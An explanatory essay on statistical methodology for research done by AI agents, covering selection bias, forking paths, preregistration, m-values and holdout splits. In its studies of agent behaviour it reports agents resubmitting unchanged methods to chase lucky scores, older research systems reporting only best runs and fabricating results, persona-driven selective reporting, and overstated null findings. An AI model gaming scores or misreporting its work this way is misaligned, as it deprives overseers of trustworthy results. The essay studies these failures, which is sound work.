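# Separating exploratory search from confirmatory testing when AI agents do research

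## Exploration, confirmation and what automated search changes

Researchers use exploratory search to find something worth claiming and confirmatory testing to check whether the claim holds. Statisticians have long advised against using the same data for both. This advice matters more now that AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps) can try hundreds of ideas in a day or two.

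Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five agents to work on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, received a score from a separate evaluator and shared the result with the other four, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. The researchers then compared the best score from roughly 150 methods with the scores of human experts' ideas. They warn that this best score is too high because it is the maximum of many noisy evaluations. The human experts also could not revise their ideas after submitting them.

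Every such score reflects both the quality of the method and the luck of one evaluation. The top method of 150 is probably both good and lucky. Its score would probably fall in a second evaluation, because the method would be just as good but is unlikely to be as lucky again.

### The two stages

In the exploratory stage of a study, a person or an agent tries hypotheses, analyses or methods and changes them in response to results. In the confirmatory stage, someone tests a claim under a rule, with both fixed beforehand. The exploring agent may see and react to results from the search data. The confirmation data, also called a holdout, are not used in the search.

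A statistical test can err by supporting a false claim or by failing to support a true one. The false positive rate, written alpha, is the probability that a test supports a claim when the claim is false. Many fields set alpha at 0.05. Power is the probability that a test supports a claim when the claim is true.

That 5% is about how often a training method with no effect would pass by accident if we collected the data again and again and ran the same test each time. The guarantee holds only if the choice of test doesn't depend on the data. If the researcher looks at the data first and then tests whichever comparison stands out, different data would have led to a different comparison. This procedure passes whenever any of the candidate comparisons would pass. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing by accident, so the chance that at least one does can exceed 5%.

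Testing on fresh data restores the guarantee against false positives, however disorderly the search was. The claim is fixed once the search ends, so if the confirmation data are independent of the search data, a false claim has the usual 5% chance of passing.

If an agent tests 100 false hypotheses, each at alpha 0.05 and on independent data, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, and the agent should expect about five. Fourteen tests are enough to make a false positive more likely than not. If the agent then retests only its best result, once, on fresh data, the chance of a false positive falls from 99.4% to 5%.

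An older remedy, the Bonferroni correction, needs no fresh data. It divides alpha by the number of tests, so with an alpha of 0.05 and 100 hypotheses, each has to pass at 0.0005. The stricter threshold reduces power, so an effect that a one-sided test would detect 80% of the time at 0.05 is detected only about 21% of the time at 0.0005. The correction also requires a count of the tests, and it is unclear what that count should be for an agent that rewrites its hypotheses after every result.

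### How far the best score overstates the truth

Many searches produce a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. The relevant quantity for these searches is selection bias, the amount by which the best of many noisy scores overstates the winner's true value.

Suppose an agent scores 150 methods, each on its own random sample of 1,000 pass/fail items, and every method has a true pass rate of 50%. The standard error of a score, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 150 this is 2.65 standard errors, so the best score should be about 4.2 points above the true rate. An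 agent that reports only its best result will therefore report about 54% for a method whose true rate is 50%. A reader who thought this was the only score would calculate a p-value (the probability of a result at least this high if the true rate were 50%) of about 0.004.

The bias grows slowly with the number of methods tried. Under the same assumptions, the best score among 15 methods is 2.7 points too high, and the best among 1,500 is 5.3 points too high. The number of test items matters more. With 100 items instead of 1,000, the best score among 150 methods would be about 13 points too high.

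The worst case is when all the candidates are equally good, because the winner's lead is then entirely due to luck. This happens in practice. Chen and colleagues found 26 cases in which agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) treats the general case. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates, and e the standard deviation of the noise that the candidates do not share. The model assumes that quality and noise are normally distributed and that the test items are fresh. The top-scoring candidate's measured lead over the average candidate then exceeds its true lead by an average of κ × e² / √(s² + e²), where κ is the expected maximum from the last calculation, 2.65 for 150 candidates. If s and e are both 1.58 points, the measured lead averages 5.9 points and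 the true lead 3.0, so the search finds a real improvement but the measured gain is about twice its size.

A test set that happens to be easy raises all the candidates' scores and leaves their order much the same, so this shared noise cancels out when they are compared. This can shrink the bias a great deal. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, logged the test score of every candidate in an automated search over standard prediction models. The bias reached only 0.27 points of accuracy, about a fifth of what a formula for independent scores predicts. The figure of 4.2 points is thus closer to an upper limit when all 150 methods are tested on the same items.

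Small test sets are another matter. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better than the version in use, and compared the final score with accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 16 items to select on, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 items it was 1 to 5 points too high. (These loops went back to the same items at every step, a practice known as adaptive reuse, which the formula above does not cover.)

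### Where the distinction comes from

De Groot's *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research* appeared in Dutch in 1956 and in English translation in 2014. De Groot accepted that researchers could run statistical tests while exploring, provided they realised that such tests "do not have evidential impact". He was also among the first psychologists to argue that researchers should register an experiment and its analysis plan in advance.

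The American statistician John Tukey defended exploration. He thought that finding the question is often more important than finding the answer, and that scientists need both exploration and confirmation. *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science* (2018) quotes him: "To try to replace either by the other is madness."

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, showed that researchers can have this problem even if they don't fish through their data, contrary to a common belief. They distinguish running many tests and reporting the best from a less visible practice, in which a researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one had the data come out differently. Their invented example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics problem when it is about health care or the military. The expected pattern might appear only among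 men, which a theory about men and ideology would explain, or only among women, which a theory about sensitivity to context would explain. The researcher sees one of these patterns, tests it once, and truthfully reports one test. Forking paths are the many defensible analysis choices that could each have led to a different reported result.

Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on a p-value has to accept questions about how they would have analyzed different data, because a p-value is itself a statement about data that never occurred. This is their answer to the concern that it may seem unfair to fault people for analyses they never ran. They also concede that multiplicity would matter little where effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

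Gelman has also objected to the vocabulary, in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025). He observes that people associate exploration with graphs and confirmation with p-values, although both are ways of checking a model. That is a fair point about techniques, since a graph or a p-value can be used in either stage. But the two stages still differ in whether the data used to test a claim also helped to shape it.

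Psychologists took up De Groot's proposal only after a crisis. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a large 2015 project that repeated published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the repetitions. Preregistration, a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis before data collection, then spread through the social sciences. Clinical trials had required something similar for years. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if free choice of analysis had been inflating the effects reported in other studies.

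Machine learning arrived at a similar arrangement by splitting data. Developers fit a model on a training set, compare versions of it on a validation set, and measure the final version on a test set that played no part in either step. The training and validation sets are search data, and the test set is confirmation data. The arrangement is easy to break by accident, as Zhang and Zhao found with their own program that selects and tunes models automatically. It seemed to beat two established competitors on 57% of 513 datasets. But the program had scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best, while the competitors used the test set only once. It had also overrun its time limit. When Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and reran a subset of the datasets, the program's win rate on that subset fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Selection on the test set accounted for only 4.8 percentage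 points of the drop, and unequal computing time for most of the rest.

### What agents change

Trying many versions of a study used to be expensive. Vaccaro compares three kinds of research by how much time and money another attempt takes and how many defensible choices researchers have. Experiments on people leave many choices open, but each new version takes months and costs money. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but the test set and metric are fixed. Experiments on AI agents are cheap to rerun and leave nearly every design choice open. In a simulated study of whether language models show a human-like bias called anchoring, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of the design. The results ranged from a strong effect in one direction to a strong effect in the other.

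The number of tries rises further when agents also do the researcher's work. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that an agent built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days on training a small language model, and found 20 changes that sped up the training. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This was a rough confirmation, since the search had not run on the larger model. Chen and colleagues report that their agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that an agent's complete analysis of a social-science dataset costs less than two dollars.

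Long chains of low-compute experiments are vulnerable to noise because the agent uses each result to choose what to try next. On one task in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), rerunning an identical configuration shifted the result more than most deliberate changes did. Of 324 follow-up experiments on that task, 194 built on an improvement that was not real.

The space of possible tries has also changed. Earlier automated systems chose from predefined options. Zhang and Zhao's program, for example, used a fixed set of model families and handwritten lists of settings, so one could in principle list everything it might have tried. Karpathy described the newer approach as a language model "writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments". Nobody can list every program such an agent might have written, so a correction that depends on the length of that list is hard to apply.

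Freedom to write code also lets an agent fit its search data almost perfectly. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop computers, a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent could change both the choice of tasks and the prediction formula, and it saw errors for only six models. Over the 34 methods it tried, the error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, whose results the researchers had withheld, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One withheld model is a limited test, but it showed no sign of the improvement that the agent saw on the other six.

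Two other properties of agents make it easier to separate the stages than it was with people. The first is that software can record every step. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 statistical models and log the code, result and reason for each one, so a reader can see the abandoned analyses as well as the reported one. Few human laboratories could produce such a record. Developers decide whether outsiders can see it, however, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that only 38% of 24 research systems had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run, although 83% had released code.

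Agents also differ from human scientists in memory. A scientist who has looked at the confirmation data cannot decide to forget them, and has to rely on colleagues or on a plan written earlier. An agent's working memory is the text its operators load into the session. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, every new attempt began as a fresh session. The researchers chose to carry over a file recording the agent's earlier attempts, along with the results the team had posted. If they had withheld both, the model would have started each new attempt with no record of the search.

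## When open-ended search is legitimate, and when its results mislead

The case for letting an agent search freely rests on a distinction that the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which people check it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream is not evidence for or against the structure, since chemists could test the structure whatever its origin.

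The same goes for an agent that has tried 1,000 hypotheses, dropped awkward data points and changed its outcome measure ten times. The later test on fresh data provides all the protection against false positives, so strict rules for the search would add none. They might also make the search worse. In one experiment on automated alignment research, agents did better when the researchers prescribed less of their workflow.

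Free search is therefore legitimate only where such a test is possible and where people can tell what it tested.

### What a free search requires

For open-ended search to be legitimate, someone must be able to obtain evidence that played no part in it. This is easy for a researcher who can write new test questions or retrain a model from a new random seed, but hard for an economist who studies past recessions. One option is to set aside part of the data before the search starts, which leaves less to search with. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes another for studies that use a language model to produce or label data. In such studies a researcher can easily p-hack by adjusting the prompt or the output format until the desired result appears. The paper proposes preregistering the test and running it on the next language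 model to come out, since nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. A failure on the new model would be hard to interpret, though, because the two models might simply label the data differently.

The claim must also be able to fail the test. Almost any result is compatible with the claim that a training method "helps in some settings", but a test could refute the claim that it cuts sycophantic answers by at least five points on a given set of questions. Using fresh data does not always make failure possible. Suppose the coffee drinkers in a health survey smoke more than other people, and an agent concludes from half of the survey that coffee damages the lungs. Coffee drinkers in the other half also smoke more, so the claim will probably pass there even if coffee is harmless. For this reason, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*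 that more analysis of observational data cannot replace an experiment designed to tell rival explanations apart.

The agent has to log its search, even when a confirmatory test follows, so that readers can see which data it opened and how many confirmatory tests it had already tried. The computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues examined Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning projects from hypothesis to paper. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the team found that the systems had run an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome, and had made up results when experiments went badly. Shah said this took a lot of sleuthing to find. The team now wants such tools to record what they tried, what failed and what they reported.

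The results of an open-ended search need to be labelled as exploratory, and the label has to cover the statistics as well as the prose. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether a behavioural dataset on 100 people held any interesting patterns. The agent compared all pairs of variables and reported the strongest result, which was that people with more education had fewer leisure activities a month (p = 0.019). It called the analysis exploratory, but the p-value looks just like one from a single planned test. A dataset with only 11 unrelated variables has 55 pairs, and the smallest of the 55 p-values would be 0.019 or lower about 65% of the time.

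The trials in a search must be harmless, because a later test cannot undo any harm they do. An agent that reanalyzes a copy of a dataset can be wrong 1,000 times and waste only its operator's resources, but an agent that tries out drug doses on patients can injure them when it is wrong. Computational research carries some risk too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two open research questions and found that one agent had saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository.

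### Noisy tests and proof checkers

In mathematics the number of failed attempts hardly matters, because earlier failures don't make a correct proof any less correct. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outdo classical ones on most random inputs. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has been certified by Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, so nobody needs to know how many wrong proofs the system wrote first.

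Whether open-ended search misleads depends on the false positive rate (alpha) of the test applied to each candidate. With alpha at 0.05, at least one of 100 false candidates will almost certainly pass. If alpha were zero, none would pass, however many the agent submitted. A sound proof checker such as Lean comes very close to zero, but it checks only the formal statement, so people still have to confirm that this statement means the same as the conjecture they care about.

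Many automatic checks fall between a p-value and a proof. A set of software tests, for instance, covers only some of the inputs a program might receive, so a longer search is more likely to produce a wrong program that passes. If one wrong program in 10,000 passes the tests, an agent that submits 10,000 wrong programs has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that sees why each attempt failed may do so much sooner. Fa and Culjak contrast software, where each failed test rules out some wrong programs, with data analysis, where each new analysis adds another plausible story. The contrast is useful, but it assumes that the software tests are thorough.

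### Wide searches and improbable hypotheses

One objection to free search applies even when claims are tested on fresh data. A scientist who tests three hypotheses usually has a reason to believe each of them. An agent that generates 10,000 may have almost no reason to believe any of them. In that case, most of what it sends to the confirmatory stage will be false, and even a properly run test will pass more false claims than true ones. John Ioannidis made a similar argument about medical research in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005).

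Let the prior be the share of hypotheses that are true among those that enter the confirmatory test. The share of confirmed claims that are true is then

prior × power / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × alpha).

Suppose an agent tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, with power 0.8 and alpha 0.05. Then 80 of the 100 true hypotheses pass, along with 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 14% of the 575 that pass are true. If those 575 go through a second independent test, 64 true hypotheses and about 25 false ones remain, so 72% of the remaining hypotheses are true.

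Each confirmation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by power divided by alpha, which here is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. The table applies this to four priors.

| Prior | True after one confirmation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% | 80% |

The objection is correct, but it is a reason to run more confirmatory tests and does not rule out a wide search. Each round of confirmation misses a fifth of the remaining true hypotheses, so only 51 of the original 100 pass three rounds. The rounds must also be independent, so a second test with the same faulty measuring instrument would not count.

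The search can also raise the prior before confirmation begins. If an agent tests each of its 10,000 hypotheses once, using an analysis it chose beforehand, and keeps only those with a p-value below 0.05, then 14% of the hypotheses that reach the confirmatory stage are true. Among those that pass the first confirmatory test, 72% are true. This works only if true hypotheses pass the agent's screening more often than false ones do. If the agent keeps changing its analysis until each hypothesis passes, true and false hypotheses pass equally often, and the prior is still 1%.

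### Whether the order of hypothesis and data matters

Methodologists disagree about how much the distinction between exploration and confirmation matters in itself. People who defend it often draw on the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed an error in the claim if there were one. An agent that runs 100 tests and reports the best result will almost always find something to report, even if every hypothesis is false, so its best result has passed a very weak test, whatever the p-value.

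Severity does not depend on which came first, the hypothesis or the data. Mayo and the statistician David Cox (2006) discuss a search through a DNA database for the person who left a sample at a crime scene. The investigators get their hypothesis from the data, perhaps after thousands of comparisons. The match is good evidence because a false match is very improbable, and each person they rule out strengthens the case against the one who matched. In this respect the DNA search is like proof checking and unlike fishing for p-values.

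Defenders of preregistration add that outsiders need some way to judge how severely a claim was tested. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in 2019 that a preregistered plan provides this, because without one a reader cannot tell how many other results would have counted as success. Nosek and colleagues, in *The preregistration revolution* (2018), also stress that people who have seen a result easily come to believe they had expected it.

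The psychologist Mark Rubin disputes the statistical part of this in *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing* (2021), arguing that an error rate belongs to a particular inference. If a researcher tests 100 hypotheses and draws a separate conclusion about each, the false positive rate for each conclusion is still 5%. The higher rate applies only to the joint claim that at least one of the 100 is true. Rubin also holds that readers can judge for themselves whether a hypothesis follows from a theory, and that it doesn't matter when the researcher thought of it.

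Both ways of counting are correct, but they measure different things. If all 100 hypotheses are false, about five will still pass, so a reader who sees only those five needs to know about the other 95.

Szollosi and colleagues, in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), object instead that preregistration does nothing for weak theories. If a theory fits almost any result, registering one of its possible predictions only records a guess. If the theory allows only one prediction, readers can work it out without a registration. This is a good argument about explanation, but it helps less with a claim such as "this training method reduces deception by four points", where there may be no theory and the number is the whole finding.

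Devezer and colleagues make the most technical criticism in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021). They show that researchers can use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it, as long as the test takes the choice into account. Suppose a researcher reports a result only when its p-value is below 0.05. If there is no effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the reported ones are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Dividing a reported p-value by 0.05 gives a valid one, so 0.01 becomes 0.2.

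The critics are right that it does not matter when a hypothesis was stated. The concern is whether, and how much, different data would have changed the claim. A correction like the one above needs a known selection rule, which a language model's search does not have. Rubin's reader, who checks whether a hypothesis follows from theory, also has a harder job when an agent can write a fluent theory for either result. Testing the claim on independent data avoids both problems. Without such data, the critics' methods matter much more.

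With an agent, unlike with a human analyst, the operator can rerun the whole search on data shuffled to remove the real effect and see how strong a result the search finds there.

### What agents find when they share a dataset

Miao and colleagues ran a version of this check as part of a larger experiment on biased search. They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each a short description of a scientist and their beliefs, and gave each persona to 20 agents. All the agents had the same data and the same request to analyze it rigorously, and none were told to find a particular result.

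Each agent worked in ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and planned the next ten. At the end it chose one of its 100 models as its finding.

On the immigration question, agents with the pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, while agents with the opposite persona tended to report that it reduces support. The two groups' estimates of the change in welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Among human research teams that had analyzed the same survey, the gap between the two camps was 2.8 points. Miao and colleagues found similar divisions on the other three questions.

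For the control, the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still disagreed in the expected directions, by 0.8 points. The shuffled data contained no real link to discover, so this gap must have come from how the agents searched and what they chose to report.

In the logs, the two sides had nearly identical results on all four questions after the first round. The gap grew over later rounds, and again when the agents picked a model to report. Part of the gap came from how the agents measured immigration. Models that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while models that used the yearly flow of new arrivals mostly gave positive ones, and the pro-immigration agents used flows more often. The agents also interpreted the same evidence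 differently. Two of them got nearly the same small negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and controlled for them.

Reviewers who saw only the final analyses mostly found nothing wrong. A separate AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Miao and colleagues also had people with doctoral-level training in statistics review 40 of the analyses. Each analysis had three of these reviewers, and a majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%), though the human reviewers did not agree with each other very well, so the exact figure means little. Reviewers could hardly have detected the bias, because it came from choosing one model out of 100 and they saw a summary of only the chosen model.

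The personas pushed the agents fairly strongly. The pro-immigration one described a scientist who approaches data analysis from that perspective, and every round began with a reminder of it. Other studies found that beliefs alone had less effect. Asher and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* According to Miao and colleagues, explicit prompting could get such agents to inflate their estimates, but suggesting a direction shifted the results only modestly.

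In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) report the same pattern from 4,946 runs with four language models and three datasets. They told every agent which quantity to estimate and gave it one of five personas, ranging from sceptical of the hypothesis to openly willing to p-hack. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the most sceptical one. The difference was modest between agents that merely expected the hypothesis to be true and those that expected it to be false.

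Miao and colleagues may have found more than Bertran and colleagues because their search was longer. Each of Bertran and colleagues' agents produced a single analysis. Miao and colleagues' opposing agents also barely differed in the first round, and diverged only after nine more rounds and a final choice. No experiment has yet varied only the number of rounds, so this explanation is only plausible.

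Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate output. It rejected about 22% of the runs by agents with neutral or merely opinionated personas, and more than half of the runs by agents with the two confirmation-seeking personas. An auditor that can see the search can evidently catch a good deal of misconduct, but conclusions still varied with the persona among the runs that passed.

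Two analyses can reach opposite conclusions even when their evidence is compatible. Fa and Culjak told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no such link in the same health survey. The first reported that symptom scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second reported essentially no change, with a p-value of 0.855. But the second agent's 95% confidence interval, converted to the same 10 units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had picked an analysis too imprecise to detect the effect, which is an easy way to produce a null result when asked for one.

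### The m-value

Researchers who cannot collect fresh data can at least check whether a reported result is typical of what other reasonable analyses would have given. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of this, the m-value, where m stands for multiverse (the set of all defensible analyses of a dataset). Unlike a p-value, which is based on how the result of one fixed analysis would vary across hypothetical new datasets, the m-value is based on how results vary across analyses of the same data.

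To calculate the m-value, they use a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap, in which they have many agents with different personas analyze the data, log every model, and discard those that fail a methodological review. They then find the share of the remaining analyses with a result at least as high as the reported one, and the share with a result at least as low. The m-value is twice the smaller share. For example, if 60 of 4,392 analyses gave a result at least as low as the reported one, the m-value would be 2 × 60 / 4,392, or 0.027. For an analysis picked at random from the whole set, the m-value would be below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

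Miao and colleagues built a set of 4,392 analyses of the immigration question for about $100, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of estimates ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. This range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents. They then placed 897 analyses by human teams within this set. Of these human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. So did 40% of the statistically significant human analyses, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses.

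They read this as a sign of selective reporting, which is probably part of the explanation, but there are other possible causes. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried, and an unusual method can give an unusual result without any selection. The agents' analyses had also passed a review for serious errors, while the human analyses were included as reported, so some of the extreme human results may be mistaken.

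The m-value also depends on which analyses the agents think of. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) point out in *ForkSCOPE* that Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice, such as the outcome measure and the control variables. Such a list can leave out a lot. Balaji and colleagues report that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into categories fixed in advance, about a third of 1,120 items fitted none of them. The m-values changed little with the choice of agent, though. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with a different agent and model, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

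A typical result can still be wrong. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, asks what readers should conclude from such an analysis. If most defensible analyses share a bias, the one that avoids it will have a low m-value. And since all 4,392 analyses use the same respondents, an accident of sampling could affect them all. An m-value can therefore show that a result depends on unusual choices, but it cannot confirm a claim as independent data can.

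### Searches that end too early

A confirmatory test protects against false claims that the search kept. It can do nothing about true ones that the search threw away.

In their two case studies, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect distribution shift in the data given to a model for tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the language model, and separate computing credits. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

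The agents were competent engineers, and the reviewers found their first ideas reasonable. But they gave up on ideas quickly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and a comparison of three methods. It stopped exploring after five hours, when it had some positive results from the first method, and ignored the other two. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered after small tests that relied on artificial changes to the data. This took less than 14 hours, and it had 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

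Suppose one of six approaches works, and an agent tries each in a quick test with 30% power. The agent will discard the good approach 70% of the time. A two-stage design would not reveal the mistake, because the discarded approach never reaches the confirmatory stage.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that agents had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the core team is also openly sceptical of forecasts that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A repeat of the second study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similarly weak paper, though the agent worked differently. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it settled on.

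Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more attractive. Before the runs, 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted p-hacking or cherry-picking. The agents instead dropped their most marketable claims in favour of negative ones. That is more honest than the behaviour Shah's team found in the older systems, but a negative result from an underpowered test also misleads if the paper presents it as a finding.

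A much larger study suggests that narrow search is common. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 agents that chose their own hypotheses within broad themes and each published a study over 12 weeks. Only 20% of their studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Without human direction, the agents kept to small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. They also often overstated null findings when reviewers judged only the text of a paper.

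One remedy is to use a more lenient threshold in the search than in the confirmatory test. An effect that a one-sided test detects 80% of the time at an alpha of 0.05 will be detected 95% of the time at 0.20. If the confirmatory test has 80% power, 76% of true hypotheses then pass both stages, up from 64% when the search uses 0.05. However, more false candidates also pass the search. If 1% of the hypotheses tested are true, the share of true claims among those that pass one confirmatory test falls from 72% to 43%, so the lenient search is worthwhile only if there is enough fresh data for a second confirmatory test.

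## Holding data back: how to split, and what it costs

The search cannot use observations kept for the confirmatory test, so splitting the data leaves less for each stage. How much researchers lose by splitting depends on how they divide the data, how many claims they carry forward, and whether they could have listed the candidates in advance.

### The steps of a split

Researchers first choose the unit to divide. In a medical study this is usually the patient rather than the visit, because visits by the same patient resemble each other and would leak information between the search data and the confirmation data if they were split across both. The researchers then randomly assign each unit to one of the two sets before the agent sees any of the data.

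Someone other than the explorer should hold the confirmation data. *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference about Causal Effects* (Fafchamps and Labonne, 2016) proposed this for economics. A third party splits the dataset, scrambles the identifiers and returns only one part. The researchers explore that part, present their results at seminars and make the changes referees ask for. Once a journal has accepted the paper, they run the agreed analysis on the other part, and the journal publishes only those results.

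An agent can search its share of the data in any way. It then produces a short list of claims, and the researchers freeze each claim and its analysis. They test each claim once on the held-back data, correcting for the number of claims. With five claims and an overall alpha of 0.05, a Bonferroni correction sets the threshold for each at 0.01.

Some research systems split their data by design. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Arbor. Its agents get scores from a development set while they search, and the system adopts a change only if it also improves the score on a separate test set. But the system reuses that test set for successive proposed changes, so it is not a single confirmatory test.

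### What a split costs in power

Suppose an agent has 200 candidate edits to a prompt, of which one helps and 199 do nothing. The researchers have 4,000 tasks and run each one with and without each edit, which gives 4,000 paired observations per edit. The useful edit has a standardized effect of 0.05, meaning its average improvement is 5% of the standard deviation of the paired differences. The tests are one-sided with a significance level of 0.05, and the chance errors in the 200 results are independent.

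On all the data, the useful edit should score 0.05 × √4,000 = 3.16 standard errors above zero. A Bonferroni correction for 200 tests lowers the p-value threshold to 0.00025, which requires a score of 3.48. The useful edit reaches that score about 38% of the time.

If the researchers split the tasks in half, the useful edit's expected score in each half is only 2.24. On the search half, it must outscore 199 useless edits. The highest score among those averages about 2.75, so the useful edit ranks first only 32% of the time. If it does, it is tested once on the other half at the 0.05 level, which requires a score of 1.64, and it passes 72% of the time. The chance of finding it is 0.32 × 0.72, or 23%.

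Carrying five edits forward helps a little. The useful edit makes the top five about 60% of the time, and when it does, it passes the stricter threshold of 0.01 about 46% of the time, so its overall chance of doing both is 28%. Carrying ten forward does slightly worse, at about 26%, because the stricter correction outweighs the better chance of making the list.

| Design | Chance of finding the effect with 4,000 pairs | Pairs needed for an 80% chance |
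|---|---|---|
| Test all 200 on all the data | 38% | about 7,500 |
| Split in half, test the top one | 23% | about 11,000 |
| Split in half, test the top five | 28% | about 9,500 |

Changing the share of tasks used for the search makes little difference. If the search uses 60% of the tasks and the top edit goes on to the confirmatory test, the chance rises from 23% to 25%.

If researchers can list the candidates before they see the data, testing all of them on the full data, with a correction for the number of tests, may well be better than splitting. The case for a split is much stronger when an agent invents each edit after seeing how the last one did, because the number of candidates is unclear. Correcting for 20,000 candidates to be safe would cut the power of the full-data test from 38% to 8%. A split works without a count of the candidates, and it can also test an edit that nobody had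 thought of when the search began.

Splitting the data is useful even when the candidates can be listed. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a contest in which one candidate had a true value of 4 and the others had a true value of 0. They computed Bonferroni-corrected 90% confidence intervals for the winner's true value. The intervals contained that value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won. An interval computed from independent confirmation data contains the true value at the stated rate whichever candidate wins.

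### Cox's analysis and split samples in economics

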